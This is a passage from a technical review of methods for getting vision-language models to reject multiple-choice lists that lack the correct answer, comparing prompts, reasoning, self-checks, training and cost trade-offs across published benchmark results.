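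LLaVA-NeXT had the opposite problem and hardly ever chose the added option. Miyai and colleagues suspect that "None of the above" was never the right answer in its multiple-choice training questions. The instruction worked better, perhaps because it states when to reject the list, while the option only makes rejection possible. But the instruction also lowered most models' accuracy on ordinary questions.

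The added option came with a request to reply with only a letter, and that request can hurt performance more than the option itself. The clearest evidence is a side experiment on 459 questions from MMMU, a harder benchmark that the team had rejected for its main test. GPT-4o answered 42.9% of the ordinary questions correctly when it could write freely, because it reasoned at length first. The letter-only request lowered this to 27.5%, and adding "None of the above" lowered it slightly further, to 24.4%. GPT-4o rejected about 20% of the faulty lists whether it could write freely or only give a letter. With the instruction but without the letter-only request, it rejected 48.4% of them and still answered 35.9% of the ordinary questions correctly. It is therefore better to let the model write more than a letter when adding the option.

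The bird and dog questions of Atabuzzaman and colleagues give the cost of the option by itself. These are their figures for long descriptions without species or breed names, in percent:

| Model | Photographs | Accuracy, original list | Accuracy, option added | Rejects list without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Birds | 64.9 | 64.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Dogs | 62.8 | 63.0 | 3.8 |
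| InternVL2.5-8B | Birds | 62.5 | 59.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Dogs | 57.5 | 48.8 | 33.5 |

The option did Qwen no harm but barely helped it. InternVL used it more, but lost up to 8.7 points of accuracy. Its accuracy fell even on the easy dog questions, from 100% to 94.7%. The false-rejection rate may be higher than these losses suggest, because accuracy doesn't fall when a model rejects a list on which it would otherwise have picked a wrong description.

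### Threats, permission and stated confidence

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested a much more forceful prompt on newer models. Its "extreme" abstention clause warns that any wrong answer could have terrible effects and that the user will be imprisoned and fined for building a poor system. It tells the model to answer only if extremely confident and otherwise to say "I Don't Know".

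Only part of their benchmark resembles multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is missing. Its 1,526 questions about long documents have no answer choices. The prompts for 553 questions on science, engineering and medicine, adapted from MMMU, do include choices, but the researchers didn't remove the correct option from any of them. Instead, they made 253 of the 553 unanswerable by cropping, masking, darkening or blurring the image, or by rewriting the question so that it had no determinate answer. The correct reply to these is "I don't know" rather than "none of the above", so the results apply to missing options only by analogy.

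The researchers also had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. The table covers the 553 questions with choices. Its last column follows from the published rates, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Prompt | Correct, answerable | Abstains, unanswerable | Abstains, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain | 60.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
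| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clause | 59.7 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Confidence rating | 57.7 | 26.6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both | 56.7 | 56.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Plain | 68.3 | 4.9 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Clause | 61.8 | 37.2 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | Confidence rating | 62.8 | 39.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | Both | 60.8 | 42.3 | 13 |

The clause helped both models by a similar amount, but GPT-5 lost many more correct answers. Claude abstained on about 14 of the 300 answerable questions and lost about 3 correct answers, so most of the answers it withheld were probably wrong. GPT-5 abstained on about 29 more questions than before and lost about 20 correct answers.

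Madhusudhan and colleagues infer from the jump in abstentions that the models have some sense of their own uncertainty and suppress it by default. That may be right, but the clause combines a threat of imprisonment with permission to say "I Don't Know", and the plain prompt doesn't mention abstaining. The same permission without the threat might have worked as well. The study didn't test this, so the threat may have had no effect.

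Stated confidence was a weak signal on these questions because Claude rated most of its answers highly, whether or not the question could be answered. Raising the cutoff so that a rating of 4 also counted as abstaining caught 58.9% of the unanswerable questions, but it also discarded about a third of the answerable ones and cut accuracy to 47.7%. The same cutoff worked much better on the long documents, where it caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions with an accuracy of 60.1%.

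The clause worked better when the defect was more obvious. When Claude had the clause and reasoned step by step, it abstained on 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for something the image couldn't show, but on only 26.2% of those with a cropped or masked image. The researchers attribute this to models abstaining when a question is plainly broken, but trying to recover an answer when some of the evidence remains. In the rain question with "rainy" deleted, the photograph is intact and the question makes sense, so nothing looks broken. Such a clause may therefore help less with absent answers than it did in these tests.

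### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the study by Madhusudhan and colleagues, general instructions to reason this way barely changed how often models abstained. Without the clause, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 60.7% to 68.0%, but it raised Claude's abstention rate on the unanswerable ones only from 1.2% to 1.6%. GPT-5's abstention rate stayed at about 5%.

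A different prompt told Claude to assess which evidence was present and which was missing, then decide whether to answer. Claude abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions, with an accuracy of 64.3%. Reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to check for a possible defect, though this prompt also allowed abstaining.

For option lists, the corresponding method is to reason about each option in turn. The prompt that Wang and colleagues used for videos tells the model to analyse the content, evaluate every option against it, and then judge whether any option "fully and correctly answers the question". If none does, the model should answer "None of the above". They tested two models on Video-MME:

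| Model | Method | Standard accuracy | Rejects, option offered | Rejects, instruction only | Reply length, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Direct answer | 65.3% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 1 token |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Option by option | 63.1% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 531 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct answer | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 8 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Option by option | 63.9% | 48.2% | 49.9% | 1,057 tokens |

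Qwen3-VL's rejection rate nearly tripled, but its replies became well over a hundred times as long, and it still chose a wrong option on about half of the lists without a correct answer. When neither the list nor the prompt mentioned that the model could reject the options, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 4.4%. Presumably, a model that finds every option wrong still answers with a letter if the prompt calls for one.

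When the option was offered, the reasoning prompt also included a sentence explaining when to choose it, which the direct prompt lacked. That sentence could account for some of the rise from 17.4% to 48.2%. The instruction-only results are a fairer comparison because both prompts gave permission to reject. Qwen3-VL gained slightly more in that comparison, 34 points, so the reasoning itself evidently made a large difference.

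Standard accuracy fell by two to three points, but the rate of false rejections is unknown here too. Prompting a model to check whether an option answers the question "fully" might well lead it to reject correct answers that are brief or loosely worded.

Describing the picture first is another form of reasoning, and it raised one model's rejection rate from 21.5% to 91.7% in Wang and Nalisnick's ten-class test. It can lower accuracy when the options are similar birds. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a description and use it to choose, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.3%. Using GPT-4o's descriptions instead raised it to 67.0%. Errors in the description carry over to the choice, so the method depends on how accurately the model perceives the subject. The bird lists all contained the right answer, and the effect on rejection with such lists is untested.

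### Asking the model to check its own answer

Miyai and colleagues tried chain-of-thought on MM-UPD by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They also tried self-reflection, in which the model answers the question, then receives it again with its answer and labels that answer true or false. The software withdraws answers labeled "false" and keeps the rest. The researchers report that both methods helped models whose main weakness was on the language side.

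Self-reflection made GPT-4o much more cautious. Its success rate on absent-answer questions rose from 52.3% to 75.1%, but its accuracy on the ordinary versions fell from 80.2% to 69.8% because it withdrew many correct answers.

A verdict of "false" also gives less information than "none of the above", because it rejects one answer without ruling out the other options. This doesn't matter when the correct answer is missing from the list, since withdrawing any answer counts as a success, but on an ordinary list someone still has to find the correct option.

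In a more elaborate version, Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second agent, the "verifier", examine the evidence and the first model's answer, then either approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know". They told the verifier that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining. With Claude in both roles and no abstention clause, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable multiple-choice questions. By the published rates, it also abstained on about half of the answerable ones, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 was more balanced, abstaining on 61.7% of the unanswerable questions and about 22% of the answerable ones, with an accuracy of 53.6%.

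Letting the two agents discuss the answer for up to three rounds restored GPT-5's accuracy to 59.1%, but abstentions on unanswerable questions dropped to 45.8%. The extra rounds mostly traded abstentions for accuracy rather than improving both, and they required more calls to the model.

### Judging each option on its own

Showing the options together encourages a model to compare them, and a model that compares options will always find a best one, even if all of them are wrong. One way to prevent this is to present the options separately. Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each option was correct, one at a time, and then chose the option with the highest probability of "yes".

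They designed this to counter the preference for long options. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on birds without species names, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 62.8% when the correct description was the short one. But it fell from 93.4% to 45.7% when the correct description was long, and from 64.9% to 58.4% when all the descriptions were equally long. The model now favored short descriptions, perhaps because long ones contain more claims that it could reject.

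With species names in the options, the results were more even, at 69.1% for short correct answers and 70.4% for long ones. The baseline with names was 50.7%, so the 69.1% is a gain of about 18 points. The paper instead compares it with 26.6%, the baseline for lists without names, which makes the gain look like 42 points.

This procedure can't reject a list, because some option always has the highest probability of "yes", even if all the probabilities are tiny. An obvious fix is to accept an option only if its probability of "yes" passes a threshold, and to reject the list if no option does. None of these studies tested this fix on images where the right answer was missing from the options.

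In text-only tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, which allows a rough estimate of how well this approach would work. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would reject all three distractors on a faulty list $0.73^3$, or 39%, of the time. It would reject all four options on a list that includes the right answer only $0.05 \times 0.73^3$, or 2%, of the time. Llama 3 70B, which rejected 42% of the wrong options, would catch just 7% of the faulty lists. Real errors probably aren't independent, but these estimates show why the approach needs a model that is very good at rejecting distractors. It also needs one query per option, which is practical for three kinds of weather but less so for a list of fifty animals.

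Atabuzzaman and colleagues told models to reject three of the four options and took the remaining one as the answer. This method also assumes that the correct answer is listed, since one option always remains. It lowered accuracy even when the correct answer was listed. On bird questions whose options were equally long descriptions without species names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.9% to 52.8% and InternVL2.5-8B from 62.5% to 56.8%. The models' reasons for eliminating options sounded plausible but often had little to do with the picture. Letting a model eliminate all four options might detect a missing answer, but because the eliminations are so unreliable, it would probably also reject many lists that contain the correct answer.

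### Training a model to reject lists

Training changes the model once, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every question as prompts and extra checks do. Miyai and colleagues instruction-tuned two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT on questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images that doesn't overlap with their benchmark.

In the training data, 60% of the questions were ordinary, 20% had the right answer removed, and 20% were paired with the wrong image. Some of the unsolvable questions included an option such as "None of the above" as the correct answer. For the rest, the correct reply was "I cannot answer." The number of options varied from two to four so that the model wouldn't depend on one list length. Ten thousand training examples were enough. Training used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adjusts small matrices added to them.

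The following percentages compare dual accuracy on absent answers with standard accuracy under the ordinary letter-only prompt:

| Model | Dual accuracy, best prompt | Dual accuracy, trained | Standard accuracy before | Standard accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 38.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 55.2 | 63.8 | 84.3 | 78.6 |

Training beat the best prompt by almost 9 points for both models, but it lowered standard accuracy by 7.8 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger one. A higher share of unsolvable examples increased rejections and reduced standard accuracy further. Some kinds of question hardly improved. Even the larger model rarely rejected the options when it was asked which piece of program code matched an image and the right code was missing. Miyai and colleagues warn that such training may also harm performance on unrelated tasks, and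 advise against it for general-use models.

The most useful part of this experiment is a comparison of what each kind of example teaches. The researchers trained the 34B model on ordinary questions plus one kind of unsolvable question at a time. The table gives the share of unsolvable questions that each resulting model rejected:

| Unsolvable examples in training | Absent answer | Incompatible list | Mismatched image |
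|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 73.9% | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| Incompatible list | 46.7% | 96.1% | 32.0% |
| Mismatched image | 55.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% |

A model trained on questions with absent answers could also reject incompatible lists, but training on incompatible lists didn't teach a model to handle absent answers. Examples that list musical instruments as kinds of weather teach a model to notice options that are obviously out of place, but not to notice that "snowy" is a poor description of rain. Training data meant to teach a model to handle absent answers therefore has to include questions where the correct answer is missing, preferably with distractors as close as those in real use.

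Such training can also make a model reject all the options too often, as it did with the small Llama model that Tam and colleagues trained on text-only questions.

### Adding a similarity signal

CLIP-UP, a method presented at the 2026 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, trains much less of the system. It uses CLIP to produce signals about how similar the image and the question are, and a few trained layers convert those signals into a form the language model can use. The approach is attractive because CLIP is good at detecting mismatches between images and questions. For example, a question about the weather should match poorly with a close-up of a chessboard.

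The absent answer is a much less favourable case. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question, $O$ the complete list and $o^*$ the right option. The ordinary question and its faulty counterpart are then

$$(v, q, O) \quad\text{and}\quad (v, q, O \setminus \{o^*\}).$$

Removing the correct option changes neither the image nor the question, so any similarity $s(v,q)$ that depends only on them stays the same. It can indicate that the photograph suits a question about weather, but not that "rainy" has been removed from the options.

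A signal can help here only if it involves the options. One could compare the image with each option and use the highest similarity, which should drop when the right answer is removed. But this method has the same trouble with near matches as CLIP-style classifiers, because "snowy" may fit a rainy street almost as well as "rainy" did. A single score for how well the image matches the whole text is even worse, because one missing word among many changes it very little.

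The training comparison by Miyai and colleagues fits this analysis, since the model trained on mismatched images was far better at rejecting those than at noticing that the correct answer was missing. A similarity-based method could therefore score well across all three kinds of unsolvable question even if it improves much less on those with missing answers.

### Rewards for rejecting

Wang and colleagues suggest that future work build rejection into the training objective, rewarding models for rejecting the options when none is correct and penalizing them for confidently picking one.

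Reinforcement learning may not always make the failure worse. In Wang and colleagues' study, MiMo-VL chose "none of the above" more often than any other model on Video-MME, even though its developers had trained it with rewards for answers that a program could check. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training may have improved its reasoning or calibration, but they had no version from before that stage to compare it with. MiMo-VL also lost its advantage when it had to write the rejection itself. A controlled test would train two versions of the same model, one with and one without option lists that lack the correct answer among the rewarded questions, and count false rejections in both.

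### When a remedy is worth its cost

Whether self-reflection is an improvement for GPT-4o depends on how often lists are faulty. It raised success on absent-answer questions by $75.1 - 52.3 = 22.8$ points and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by $80.2 - 69.8 = 10.4$ points. If $r$ is the share of faulty lists and all errors are equally bad, self-reflection pays when

$$22.8\,r > 10.4\,(1-r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{10.4}{10.4 + 22.8} \approx 31\%.$$

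If fewer than about 31% of the lists lack the right answer, GPT-4o makes fewer errors without self-reflection.

Errors are seldom equally bad, however. Let accepting a wrong option on a faulty list cost $k$ times as much as losing a right answer on an ordinary one. The gain then counts $k$ times, and the condition becomes

$$r > \frac{10.4}{10.4 + 22.8\,k}.$$

Self-reflection breaks even when 19% of the lists are faulty at $k = 2$, 8% at $k = 5$, and 4% at $k = 10$. A doctor who could miss an infection because the model chose "healthy" has a large $k$. Someone sorting holiday photographs may have a $k$ below 1, since a slightly wrong label is less annoying than often getting no label. At $k = 0.5$, self-reflection is worthwhile only if nearly half of the lists are faulty.

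The same formula works for any remedy with a known loss on ordinary questions and a known gain on faulty ones. For the added option, the table assumes that the model rejects nothing when it can reply only with one of the other letters:

| Remedy | Loss, ordinary | Gain, faulty | Break-even, $k = 1$ | Break-even, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection, GPT-4o | 10.4 | 22.8 | 31% | 4% |
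| Added option, InternVL2.5-8B, dogs | 8.7 | 33.5 | 21% | 2.5% |
| Added option, InternVL2.5-8B, birds | 3.2 | 17.7 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Option-by-option reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.1 | 30.8 | 9% | 1.0% |

The rows come from different questions and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The measured loss for option-by-option reasoning is also too low, because it leaves out false rejections. The self-reflection figures depend on MM-UPD's strict scoring, so a user who asks each question once might see a different loss and gain.

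For self-reflection, the calculation also errs in the other direction, because it counts the right answers that GPT-4o withdrew on ordinary lists but ignores the wrong ones. This makes no difference if a wrong answer carries the same penalty as a withdrawal. If the penalty is five times as large, each wrong answer withdrawn saves four units. Withdrawing wrong answers on just 2.6% of the ordinary lists would then make up for the right answers lost on 10.4% of them, and self-reflection would be worthwhile even if no list were ever faulty. This is quite possible, since GPT-4o originally failed 19.8% of the ordinary questions, but checking it would require a study that reports wrong answers and withdrawals separately, not just accuracy.

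Without that information, the simple formula is a cautious guide for serious errors. If a wildlife project's species list covers 98% of its photographs, the correct species is missing for 20 of every 1,000. At GPT-4o's rates, self-reflection would prevent about 5 wrong identifications among those 20 and lose about 102 right ones among the other 980. It would be worthwhile only if preventing one wrong identification mattered at least as much as losing about 22 right ones.
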